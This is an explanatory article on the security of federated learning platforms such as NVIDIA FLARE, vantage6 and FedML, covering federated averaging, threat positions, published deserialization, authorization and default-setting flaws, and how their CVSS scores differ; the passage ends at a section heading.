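# Security of federated learning platforms: known vulnerabilities and proposed defences

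## Federated learning platforms and the parties who must trust one another

Federated learning is a method of training one machine learning model on data that stay with the organisations or devices that hold them. Hospitals can use it, for instance, to build a model that outlines tumours in brain scans without sharing the scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and returns only the changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A central computer averages those changes and sends the improved model back to the hospitals. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed training on what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it to a data centre, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Federated analysis applies the same idea to statistics.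 The data holders compute counts, averages or the quantities needed for a regression, and share only those results.

A federated learning platform is the software that runs either kind of work across several organisations or devices. The data holder, which most papers call the "client", is the hospital, company or phone that keeps the data and computes on them. The coordinating server sends out the model and combines the model updates, which are the parameter changes that data holders send back. The analyst is the researcher who submits the queries, models or code.

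The hospitals, server operator and analyst in a federated learning platform cannot fully check one another. Each hospital runs a program somebody else wrote. The server operator averages numbers computed from data it never sees, and the analyst has to trust both the hospitals and the operator for the result. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper on federated learning that the method still requires some trust in the server.

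### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The coordinating server selects data holders. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected data holders download the current model and a training program.
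3. Each data holder runs the program on its own data and obtains an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, often dropping the slowest participants.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The work in step 3 is ordinary gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of records $b$, computes the gradient of the error (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and moves the parameters $w$ a short way in the opposite direction:

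$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the batch and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the move. A hospital with 600 records that uses batches of 50 and goes through its data five times makes 60 such moves before it reports back, while a hospital with 100 records makes 10 with the same settings.

Federated averaging then weights each data holder by its number of records. If data holder $k$ has $n_k$ records, the $K$ participants together have $n$, and $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the model that $k$ ends with and the model $w_t$ it received, the new shared model is

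$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write the rule in this form, averaging changes to the model, while McMahan and colleagues average the complete models. The two versions give the same result because the weights add up to one.

Take three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records, and follow a single parameter. The hospitals return changes of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The weighted average is

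$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times (-0.1) = 0.02 + 0.03 - 0.06 = -0.01$$

If the parameter started at 0.50, it is now 0.49. Averaging the complete models gives the same result. The hospitals end at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and their weighted average is 0.07 + 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.49.

An unweighted average would have been about +0.07, so the record counts alone reversed the sign. This matters for security because the server has no data to check those counts. Someone who receives only the new model learns that the parameter fell by 0.01, while the server's operator also has all three changes and knows which hospital sent each one.

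Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often fails to produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Every round therefore begins with one common model, so every participant regularly receives a fresh copy.

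### Hospitals and phones, simulations and live data

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings by who holds the data. A cross-silo federation joins a few known organisations, typically 2 to 100. The server can address each one by name, and each is almost always available and may take part in every round. A cross-device federation draws on up to ten billion phones or sensors. Each round uses perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them, and 5% or more of those drop out. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and most devices take part in a given training task only once. Google trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple has done so for its QuickType keyboard.

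This difference affects what trust can be based on. Hospitals can sign an agreement, inspect the code beforehand and exclude a partner who misbehaves. Negotiating with a million phone owners is impractical, and the server cannot build a record of a device's behaviour if the device never returns. *Federated learning frameworks* (Chavero-Diez, Hernandez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 platforms, notes that biomedical research is mostly cross-silo. Most of the platforms discussed below primarily serve that setting.

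Much published work simulates federation on a single machine. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (Soudan, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared four platforms by running the server and all the data holders on one workstation, with a public set of digit images. This is a reasonable way to measure the platforms' training time and memory use, but it tests little of their security, because the setup has no outsiders on the network and uses no patient data. Platforms for real use have to add authentication, encryption and deployment on other people's machines, and the code for each addition can contain errors.

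Sources do not always agree on whether a platform is a simulator or a production system. Chen and colleagues list Flower, one of the best-known platforms, as a simulator only. Avent and colleagues put it among the production-oriented systems, and Chavero-Diez and colleagues rate its maturity at 8–9 on a nine-point scale of technology readiness, the same as NVIDIA FLARE, OpenFL and vantage6. Flower's documentation covers encrypted connections and the authentication of data holders, so the simulator label looks too narrow. Some platforms are designed for both purposes. In *NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Cheng and colleagues (2022) describe a simulator that runs jobs the same way as a live deployment, so a researcher can move components from a laptop to a hospital network unchanged. This saves work, but practices adopted in simulation can also carry over into deployment.

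Federated learning is still rarely deployed in medicine. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 612 healthcare studies, of which only 5.2% concerned clinical applications in practice. There is therefore little experience of how these platforms perform against real attackers.

### What travels between the parties

For a data holder, the practical questions are what arrives on its machines and what leaves them. Platforms differ a good deal on both.

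Platforms in the largest group exchange model updates. In NVIDIA FLARE, made by the chipmaker NVIDIA, a server assigns tasks, such as "train on these parameters", and the data holders return results. Researchers have used it to predict the course of COVID-19 in patients and to outline brain lesions in scans. Flower comes from Flower Labs, a company with roots in research at the University of Cambridge. The Flower paper had 1,363 citations by September 2025, the most of the 17 papers that Chavero-Diez and colleagues reviewed. FedML began as a research library at the University of Southern California and, like Flower, supports both cross-silo and cross-device work. FATE, made by the Chinese online bank WeBank, targets large federations of companies. Süwer and colleagues mark it as no longer maintained because they found fewer than ten code changes in two years.

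*OpenFL*, by Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022), who work mainly at Intel and the University of Pennsylvania, describes a platform that also exchanges updates. Unusually, participants agree on a written plan and share the model code by hand before training starts. The plan fixes the possible tasks, so the server can choose among them during training but cannot send arbitrary commands. A federation of 71 clinical sites around the world used OpenFL to train a model that finds the boundaries of glioblastoma, a malignant brain tumour.

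Other platforms send the researcher's own code to the data. PySyft, from the open-source community OpenMined, gives the researcher invented data with the same structure as the real data. The researcher writes code using the invented data and submits it as a request, and the data holder decides whether to run the code on the real records. Süwer and colleagues regard PySyft mainly as a foundation for experiments.

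The platform vantage6 is more common in hospital research. Its software record, *vantage6* (2026), lists the Dutch cancer organisation IKNL, the Maastro radiotherapy clinic, the Erasmus MC hospital and several partners as its creators. The analyst packs an algorithm into a container, a sealed bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. In *Making head and neck cancer clinical data Findable-Accessible-Interoperable-Reusable to support multi-institutional collaboration*, each hospital's machine automatically downloaded an identical copy of the container when a request came in. Each hospital's configuration determines which containers may run there. Health-RI's *PLUGIN Healthcare* describes the largest plan for vantage6, a network for data from electronic patient records that Health-RI aims to bring to all 70 hospitals in the Netherlands.

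DataSHIELD, an academic project that began in 2009, lets analysts call only functions from a permitted list, so they cannot send models or code of their own. The functions return summaries, such as a table of counts or the intermediate sums of a regression. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report in *DataSHIELD* that in most cases the combined answer is mathematically identical to an analysis of the pooled records. DataSHIELD's users include the LifeCycle project, the EU Child Cohort Network and ORCHESTRA. Its vocabulary can mislead newcomers, because it calls the data holder's machine the "server" and the analyst's machine the "client".

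These groups overlap. In the round that Avent and colleagues describe, a training program is sent out with the model, so code travels even when the purpose is to exchange updates. The study *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* adapted vantage6 to train a deep learning model, so it carried both code and updates. FLARE and Flower can also compute federated statistics. *Supercharging Federated Learning with Flower and NVIDIA FLARE* (2024) demonstrates Flower applications running inside FLARE, which makes a data holder dependent on two codebases. An assessment of a particular installation should establish which of these exchanges it permits.

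### Who could attack, and from where

Avent and colleagues define adversaries by their access. Anyone with full control of a hospital's machine counts as a data holder, whether an administrator or an intruder. Including an outsider, there are four positions to consider.

| Position | What a person there can see | What that person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Services exposed to the internet; the finished model, if the federation publishes it | Nothing, without a flaw or a stolen credential |
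| Analyst | Every result the platform releases, possibly from many runs with different settings | The queries, models or code that data holders run |
| Data holder | Its own data, and each version of the shared model it receives | Its training data, its update and the record count it reports |
| Operator of the coordinating server | Each separate update, unless secure aggregation reveals only their sum | The model and tasks that go out, the choice of participants, the average |

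Platform makers have focused most of their security work on keeping outsiders out. In FLARE, each party receives a kit with a certificate, and both ends of a connection must prove their identity. The data holders' machines open no ports and only make outgoing connections to the server, so the server is the main target an outsider can reach.

A party in any of these positions may be honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A malicious party also departs from the protocol. In the example of the three hospitals, an honest-but-curious operator would compute −0.01 correctly and then study the +0.2 that came from the smallest hospital. A malicious operator might send that hospital a different model from the one the others received. Many proofs that a defence is secure cover only the honest-but-curious case. Protection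 against a party in one position also doesn't carry over to parties in other positions. Avent and colleagues point out that a system that guards well against a malicious analyst may offer no protection against a malicious server.

In practice, the four positions can overlap. One person may hold two of them, as when a hospital's own researcher submits the analysis, or two parties may collude. The coordinating role can also be split. In vantage6, according to Health-RI, the central server passes messages while one of the participating nodes combines the results. FL-Net, built by Süwer and colleagues, runs its aggregator at a randomly chosen site. A hospital that takes on this job may gain access to the same information as a coordinating server, and its partners should know that before they join.

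### Software flaws and design limits

Reports of weaknesses in these platforms mix two kinds of problem that call for different responses. One is a software flaw, where the software departs from its intended design. For example, FLARE's design admits only parties with a valid certificate, so an error that let in a party without one would be a flaw. The developers could fix it, and a data holder that installed the new version would have the protection the design intended.

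Plain federated averaging has a privacy limit that remains even when the code works exactly as intended. The server's operator receives the +0.2 from the smallest hospital because the server needs that number to compute the average. Avent and colleagues state that basic federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy, and that someone who knows the previous model and one update can sometimes infer a training example. Since no patch can remove this limit, the options are to use a different mechanism, which usually reduces speed or accuracy, or to accept the risk. DataSHIELD's developers openly accept some risk. Avraam and colleagues write that eliminating the risk of disclosure entirely would severely limit what researchers could do with the data, so their controls aim to make disclosure unlikely.

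Whether an event counts as a security flaw depends on the platform. On vantage6, a hospital's machine routinely runs programs from outside, and the hospital protects itself by deciding which programs to allow. On a platform whose data holders expect to receive only numbers, a message that makes the machine run a program is a serious flaw. Readers therefore need to know what a platform's designers intended before they can classify a reported problem.

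Some problems fit neither category. OpenFL includes a tool for issuing certificates that Foley and colleagues intend only for testing, and they recommend an outside certificate authority for production. A consortium that uses the test tool in production weakens its own protection, even though the software works and the design is sound. Neglect is another such problem. A flaw in an unmaintained platform can be patched in principle, but a hospital may wait indefinitely for someone to do it.

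The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system is a public record of software flaws. It gives a reported flaw an identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that developers and hospital security teams know they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score is higher if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no account or help from a user, and can use it to read data, alter data or stop the service. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score does not account for where the software runs, so a flaw scores the same on a student's laptop as on a server in front of a cancer registry. Design limits seldom receive a CVE identifier. A platform with no CVEs may have careful developers, or few people may have looked for flaws. In either case,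 the updates it is designed to send can still reveal information about patients.

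## Flaws in how platforms read messages and check permissions

When a hospital joins a federation, its machine reads messages from someone else's computer, and the coordinating server reads messages from the hospital. Many reported flaws in federated learning platforms occur when the receiving program converts the bytes of a message into data it can use, or when it checks whether the sender has permission to make the request.

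### How loading data can run code

A model in a computer's memory is an object, a structure that holds arrays of numbers together with names and settings. To send it over a network, a program converts it into a sequence of bytes (serialization), and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object (deserialization).

Some formats can describe only data. A message in JSON, a text format common on the web, can contain only numbers, strings, true and false, an empty value, lists and named fields. The numbers may be false, and a huge message may exhaust the machine's memory, but the format has no way to express a function call.

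Loading a message in Python's pickle format can run code chosen by the sender. Pickle is designed to save and restore almost any Python object, including types that a programmer has invented, so a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Those instructions can name a function for Python to call during loading. In an ordinary pickle, these calls only rebuild the object, but an attacker who writes the pickle can name a harmful function instead. Inspecting the finished object doesn't prevent the attack, because the function has already run. Encrypting the connection doesn't help either, because encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't restrict what the sender puts in it. NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA FLARE, calls pickle insecure for this reason.

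When a federated learning platform trains a model across ten hospitals for 100 rounds, the server loads 1,000 updates from machines it does not control, and each hospital loads 100 models from the server. Harmful code that runs on the server can reach the shared model and every separate update. On a hospital's machine, it runs next to the patient records. Developers still had a practical reason to choose pickle. NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* explains that pickle handles most objects automatically, while safer methods require someone to write conversion code for each type.

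### Unsafe loading in FLARE, vantage6 and FedML

FLARE 2.0 used pickle for messages between the server and the data holders. NVIDIA writes that it accepted some security risk in return for ease of use, assuming that the participating machines were physically secure and that TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, verified their identities. NVIDIA replaced pickle after others raised concerns.

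The public record for 2022 lists three FLARE flaws of this type. Each has a score of 9.8, and an attacker on the network could exploit any of them without an account.

The first, CVE-2022-31604, was in the module that handles certificates, the digital documents that parties use to prove their identity. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022), the module used pickle to transport the credentials of the certificate authority, which vouches for the other parties. The module therefore loaded untrusted data. CVE-2022-31605 involved YAML, a text format for settings files. Release Alert, a site that tracks software releases, attributes it to FLARE using a general loading function when a restricted one was available. NVIDIA fixed both in version 2.1.2.

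The third flaw, dated August 2022 in OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), was the use of pickle itself. The advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database Vulners, credits Oliver Sellwood and Elias Hohl with the discovery and offers no workaround. Users had to move to version 2.1.4, which uses the MessagePack data format. The advisory lists every version before 2.1.4 as affected, although NVIDIA's security overview says version 2.1 stopped using pickle. The advisory is the safer guide for anyone running an early 2.1 release.

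A fourth FLARE flaw from 2022, unrelated to loading objects, let an outsider make the system unavailable because the administration interface did not limit the resources that requests could use. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-695* (2026) scores it 7.5 and lists 2.0.16 as the fixed version.

By default, vantage6 used pickle to serialize algorithms' inputs and outputs. OSV's *Pickle serialization vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2023) reproduces the developers' description of the flaw, CVE-2023-23930. It affected everyone who submitted tasks with the default setting, and the workaround was to select JSON. A hospital on vantage6 runs outside programs by design, but its approval of an algorithm does not cover instructions hidden in the data that the algorithm later reads. Results were also pickled, which exposed the people who opened them.

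CVE-2026-5536, from April 2026, is a flaw in the FedML component that receives network messages. An attacker can reach it without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) lists versions up to 0.8.9 as affected and names no fixed version. The reporter contacted the vendor early and received no answer. For a data holder, this is worse than a flaw with a higher severity score and a patch, because the only protection left is to keep strangers from reaching the server.

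### FOBS, FLARE's replacement for pickle

NVIDIA's *Serialization* states that FOBS, the Flare Object Serializer, replaced pickle because of security concerns, and the longer guide to message serialization calls it a "drop-in replacement for Pickle for security purposes". FOBS is therefore a fair test of two common remedies, data-only formats and lists of permitted types.

FOBS has two layers. The lower one, MessagePack, handles ten kinds of plain value, such as numbers, strings, bytes and lists. The upper one converts richer objects into those values and back, using a small piece of code for each type, which NVIDIA calls a decomposer. In the documentation's example, a decomposer turns an object with a number, a name and a timestamp into a list of three items, and the receiver rebuilds the object from that list. FOBS raises an error if a program tries to serialize an object whose type has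 no decomposer.

A FOBS message names the type of object to rebuild, because the same data, such as a list of three items, could belong to many types. In April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24186. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* explains that FOBS loaded the named type without first checking the name. A participant with valid credentials could use this to run code on the server that combines the updates. Version 2.7.2 adds a list of permitted built-in types, and FOBS checks the name against it before loading anything.

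For example, a receiver might keep a list of three allowed types: array, timestamp and training result. When a message labelled "array" arrives, the receiver finds the label on the list and rebuilds the array. If a label is not on the list, the receiver rejects the message. The receiver must check the label before loading the message because, as with pickle, malicious code could otherwise run during loading.

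NVIDIA's documentation suggests part of the reason why a system built around registered types lacked this check. FOBS automatically accepts all enumerations (types with a fixed set of values), and it treats every other class without its own decomposer as a dataclass, a simple container for values. These generic rules spare users from writing a lot of conversion code, as people expect of a drop-in replacement, but they leave the receiver no short, explicit list of types to check against. The error for unsupported types also appears when the sender's program serializes an object. A malicious sender can use a different program, so the protection has to be at the receiving end.

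NVIDIA's communication guide describes FOBS as preventing arbitrary code execution and allowing only "explicitly supported and registered" types. That description was wrong before version 2.7.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), the official record, lists all earlier versions as affected. Read literally, that covers all of the nearly four years that FLARE had relied on FOBS for safety.

Still, FOBS was probably better than what it replaced. Anyone on the network could exploit the 2022 pickle flaw, while exploiting the FOBS flaw required a participant's credentials. Part of that improvement may come from FLARE's separate authentication of every message, introduced in version 2.5, rather than from FOBS. The FOBS weakness was in the layer that turns data back into objects, where rebuilding arbitrary types reintroduces the problem that a data-only format is meant to remove. NVIDIA's account gives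 no reason to blame MessagePack, the format underneath that layer.

Platforms can instead limit the kinds of data they send. OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview* describes messages whose fields the developers define in advance, such as a task name or a named array of numbers. Participants share the training code by hand before a run, so it never travels in these messages. FLARE has moved in the same direction for the largest part of its traffic. Version 2.7.2 sends PyTorch model parameters in safetensors, a format that holds arrays without pickle's instructions. A fixed message structure protects a receiver only if no field contains bytes that a program later loads as an object. It also restricts researchers, who had to convert unsupported objects into arrays or raw bytes themselves after FLARE dropped pickle.

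Lists of permitted types have a similar drawback. FLARE 2.7.2 lets developers add custom types to the list at run time, and many research projects could not run without that option. But each added type is another that a stranger's message can cause the server to build, so a consortium has reason to review additions as carefully as it reviews code.

### Proving identity and limiting permissions

NVIDIA's security overview distinguishes authentication, which checks that a party is who it claims to be, from authorization, which checks that the party may do what it is attempting. At a hospital, a badge shows that its wearer is a nurse, and a separate rule determines whether nurses may open the drug cabinet.

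An early authentication flaw in vantage6, CVE-2023-23929, involved refresh tokens. vantage6 issues a refresh token after a user logs in, and the user's software can exchange this string of characters for new access without asking for the password again. In *CVE-2023-23929* (2023), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that these tokens remained valid indefinitely. It scores the flaw 8.8 and recommends a validity of 24 to 48 hours. Someone who copied a token could have kept access as that user for a year or more, whereas a 48-hour limit would have made the token useless within two days. Version 3.8.0 fixes the flaw.

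FLIP, an open-source platform for training medical imaging models across hospitals, doesn't limit login attempts, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-33879* (2026). An attacker can therefore try many passwords, including ones stolen from other websites. FLIP's users come from outside the organisation that runs it, which makes password reuse more likely. At ten attempts per second, an attacker can make 864,000 guesses a day, while a limit of five attempts every 15 minutes would reduce that to 480. When the record appeared in March 2026, it was unclear whether a patch existed for version 0.1.1 and earlier.

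A platform can verify a user's identity correctly and still give that user too much power. In vantage6, organisations that work together form a collaboration, which has its own administrators. imfht's *vantage6 — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a list of 19 CVEs published between March 2023 and June 2025, includes CVE-2024-32969, which let those administrators extend their influence by expanding the collaboration. The flaw's severity score is only 2.7 because a person must already be an administrator to exploit it.

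Other entries on the list show how many small decisions an access system has to get right. CVE-2023-28635 could give unintended access when a resource's name was a whole number, presumably because the software also identified resources by number. In CVE-2023-22738 the platform failed to preserve permissions properly, and in CVE-2023-41881 linked resources remained after somebody deleted a collaboration. Judging by their titles, about six of the 19 entries concern logins, passwords or tokens, about five concern permissions, and only one concerns deserialization. A security review of vantage6 that looked only for unsafe loading would have missed most of its recorded problems.

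The most severe authorization flaw is in FLARE's dashboard, a website for managing users. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) classifies it as an authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. In flaws of this class, the software looks up a record by an identifier in the request without checking whether the requester is allowed to access that record. The flaw scored 9.8 because an attacker needed no login and the possible effects included altered data, disclosed information and code execution. NVIDIA's notes for version 2.7.2 describe the FOBS fix in detail but do not mention the dashboard, so an administrator who read only those notes would have missed the most severe of the three flaws that the release fixed. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), which summarises NVIDIA's separate announcement, covers all three.

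The remaining one, CVE-2026-24204, is a path traversal flaw, in which a program meant to share files from one folder accepts a file name that leads outside it. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Flare SDK Improper Input Validation Path Traversal (CVE-2026-24204)* (2026) reports that an attacker needs only a low-privilege account, and that the risk is high for confidentiality and absent for data integrity. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24204* gives a score of 6.5. NVIDIA's fix checks that a requested file is inside the permitted folder. FedML also has a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-5535, which imfht lists with a score of 4.3.

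The usual remedy for weak authentication is mutual TLS, in which the two sides check each other's certificates. FLARE and OpenFL use it. FLARE also attaches a token to each later message, and each site can apply its own rules about what each role may do.

Certificates keep outsiders away from a server that loads messages unsafely, but they did not protect against the FOBS flaw, which participants with valid certificates could exploit. A federation has to plan for a dishonest participant or an intruder on a hospital's machine.

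The system's security also depends on how people hand out the credentials. In FLARE's original procedure, one project administrator generates a startup kit for each party, including the private key that party uses to prove its identity. NVIDIA advises sending the kit and its password by different routes and acknowledges that the procedure relies on trust in the people involved. *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a new alternative in which each participant creates and keeps its own private key, and the administrator only approves a certificate request. The same release further hardens the dashboard and data loading.

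### Default settings

Few hospitals change every setting of the software they install, so an unsafe default can persist for years. In January 2024 the developers of vantage6 disclosed that its containers for servers and data holders included a configuration for SSH, a protocol for controlling a machine remotely. It allowed password logins as root, the user with full control. *CVE-2024-21653 (GCVE-0-2024-21653)* (2024), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, repeats the developers' assessment that a proper deployment does not expose the SSH service and so runs no risk, "but not all deployments are ideal". The developers changed the default in version 4.2.0.

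*GHSA-FGMC-2HQJ-86V4* (CVE Reports, June 2026) states that vantage6 servers up to version 4.2.3 came with a default administrator username and password. Unless an operator changed them, anyone who could reach the server could take control of it.

A safe default protects people who never change the settings. FLARE uses mutual TLS unless an administrator selects one of two weaker options: encryption with proof of the server's identity only, or no encryption, for servers behind a secure proxy. Flower's *Enable TLS for Secure Connections* strongly recommends that operators turn on encryption in production. This is sound advice, but operators may forget to follow it, especially if their project began as a simulation on one laptop.

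Switching to a safer default can still leave work for existing users. Pickle was a default in vantage6, and the developers could replace it with JSON in a new release, but algorithms already written for pickle might need changes before they worked with JSON. A new default also may not change an installation that keeps its old configuration files, so an administrator has to check the settings after an upgrade.

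### Scores, fixes and known exploitation

The table lists the flaws in message loading, identity checks, permissions and defaults. "None known" means that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks or public demonstration when it assessed the flaw. Flower, FATE and OpenFL are not in the table, but they may still have flaws.

| Platform and identifier | Published | Kind of flaw | Access needed | Score | Fixed in | Exploitation |
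|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, CVE-2022-21822 | 2022 | No limit on resource use | None | 7.5 | 2.0.16 | Not stated |
| FLARE, CVE-2022-31604 | July 2022 | Deserialization, certificate module | None | 9.8 | 2.1.2 | Not stated |
| FLARE, CVE-2022-31605 | 2022 | Deserialization, settings files | None | 9.8 | 2.1.2 | Not stated |
| FLARE, CVE-2022-34668 | August 2022 | Deserialization, pickle | None | 9.8 | 2.1.4 | Public write-up |
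| FLARE, CVE-2026-24186 | April 2026 | Deserialization, FOBS | Participant's credentials | 8.8 | 2.7.2 | None known |
| FLARE, CVE-2026-24178 | April 2026 | Authorization, dashboard | None | 9.8 | 2.7.2 | None known |
| FLARE, CVE-2026-24204 | April 2026 | Path traversal | Ordinary account | 6.5 | 2.7.2 | No public exploit |
| vantage6, CVE-2023-23929 | March 2023 | Authentication, tokens never expire | Not stated | 8.8 | 3.8.0 | Not stated |
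| vantage6, CVE-2023-23930 | October 2023 | Deserialization, pickle as default | Highly privileged account | 5.5 or 7.2 | 4.0.0 or 4.0.2 | None known |
| vantage6, CVE-2024-21653 | January 2024 | Unsafe default, SSH | None | 6.5 or 9.8 | 4.2.0 | None known |
| vantage6, CVE-2024-32969 | May 2024 | Authorization, collaborations | Collaboration administrator | 2.7 | Not stated | Not stated |
| vantage6, GHSA-FGMC-2HQJ-86V4 | June 2026 | Unsafe default, administrator password | None | 6.9 | Affects up to 4.2.3 | Not stated |
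| FedML, CVE-2026-5536 | April 2026 | Deserialization | None | 6.9 or 7.3 | None listed | Not stated |
| FedML, CVE-2026-5535 | April 2026 | Path traversal | Not stated | 4.3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| FLIP, CVE-2026-33879 | March 2026 | Authentication, unlimited login attempts | None | None yet | Unclear | Not stated |

A separate group of flaws involves how platforms handle researchers' own programs. PySyft has had a code-execution flaw, and a flaw in vantage6 could let a malicious algorithm read other algorithms' files. OSV's *CVE-2026-54533* (2026) lists the vantage6 flaw as fixed in version 5.0.0.

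None of these records describes an attack on a working federation. That is mildly reassuring, but CISA assessed the FOBS and dashboard flaws only a day after NVIDIA published them, so its finding is weak evidence about the months that followed. Of the three FLARE flaws from April 2026, the path traversal flaw was checked slightly later, in May, when Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) found no public exploit.

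Reports can also overstate the risk of exploitation. CVELogic's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) rates the vantage6 pickle flaw a high exploit risk and warns that public exploits are available. Its evidence is a single tagged reference, probably the general article about pickle's dangers that the vantage6 developers linked in their advisory. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) shows CISA's September 2024 assessment, which found no exploitation.

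### Why one flaw has several scores

GitHub, where the developers published their advisory, scores the SSH default in vantage6 at 6.5 (medium), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scores it at 9.8 (critical). A hospital with a rule to patch critical flaws within two days, for example, would apply that deadline only if it used the NVD score. CIRCL's entry includes both calculations, so readers can see where they differ.

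Version 3.1 of CVSS adds two numbers. One measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw, and the other measures the damage. When the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the formulas are

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

The first four letters stand for the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to help. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality (an attacker can read data), integrity (an attacker can alter data) and availability (an attacker can stop the service). Each loss counts as 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. The sum is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

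GitHub and NVD agree about the first number. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, without special difficulty, an account or help from a user:

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.887$$

They disagree about the damage. GitHub assumes low losses of confidentiality and integrity and no loss of availability. NVD assumes that all three losses are high:

$$\text{GitHub: } 6.42 \times (1 - 0.78 \times 0.78 \times 1) = 2.514, \qquad 3.887 + 2.514 = 6.401 \rightarrow 6.5$$

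$$\text{NVD: } 6.42 \times (1 - 0.44 \times 0.44 \times 0.44) = 5.873, \qquad 3.887 + 5.873 = 9.760 \rightarrow 9.8$$

NVD's assumption fits a machine whose SSH service is open to the internet and whose password an attacker has obtained, because root can do anything inside the container. The developers took into account that most installations never expose the service. A hospital can't tell from either number which case applies to it, but it can find out in minutes by checking whether the port is open.

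The disagreement then spread to other databases. Vulners' *PYSEC-2024-33* (2024) reproduces an entry from a database of flaws in Python packages, with a score of 9.8. In July 2026 that database added a second entry for the same flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2003* (2026), with a score of 6.5. An automated scanner could report either score or count the flaw twice.

Databases disagree about both the severity of the pickle flaw in vantage6 and the version that fixes it. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) gives the flaw a score of 5.5 and places the patch in version 4.0.0. The ratings in OSV's copy of the developers' advisory produce a score of 7.2, and that entry lists 4.0.0 and 4.0.1 as still affected, with the fix in 4.0.2. Both scores assume that an attacker already has a highly privileged account. The lower score also assumes that the attacker could alter little data and could not stop the service,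 which is hard to reconcile with pickle's ability to run code. Version 4.0.2 or later is the safer choice for a hospital because it is patched according to both entries.

Scores for different platforms are even harder to compare. FLARE's pickle flaw scored 9.8 because an attacker needed no account. The FOBS flaw has the same damage ratings but scores 8.8, solely because an attacker needs a participant's credentials. FedML's deserialization flaw also requires no account, but VulDB, which assigned its identifier, rated all three losses as low. Those ratings yield 7.3 under CVSS version 3.1, which is the score on imfht's list, and 6.9 under version 4.0, which uses a different method. With the FLARE flaws' damage ratings, FedML's flaw would score 9.8 under version 3.1. An administrator who sorted the flaws by score would put FedML's below the FOBS flaw, which has a patch, even though FedML's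 requires no credentials and has no listed fix.

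## Running researchers' code on the data holder's machines

PySyft and vantage6 are designed to run outside researchers' programs on a data holder's machines, using its private records. A hospital that installs either platform has to decide which programs may run and what each one can access, because refusing all outside code would defeat the platform's purpose.

### Approval, allow-lists and isolation

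Human approval means a person working for the data holder reads the code and decides whether to run it. An allow-list names the functions or programs that may run, and the software refuses everything else. Isolation limits what a program can reach while it runs, for example by giving it one folder of data and no network connection.

Suppose a researcher submits a program that computes the average age of stroke patients, with one extra line that copies the hospital's password file. A reviewer may spot the line, but a tired one can miss it. An allow-list blocks the program unless someone has listed it, but an administrator can list a program without reading it. If the program runs in isolation, the line fails because the program can't reach the password file.

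An allow-list often records earlier approvals. A tool from OpenMined, the community behind PySyft, can approve a job automatically if every script in it matches a name and a hash that the data holder has accepted for that researcher. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any character changes. A match shows that the data holder accepted this exact script, but not that the script is safe.

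Lecture slides from UT Austin rank ways of isolating a program by strength. A package environment is near the bottom, because it gives a program its own software libraries but puts no real barrier around it. A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A virtual machine is the strongest of the three and imitates a whole computer with its own kernel.

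### From submission to result

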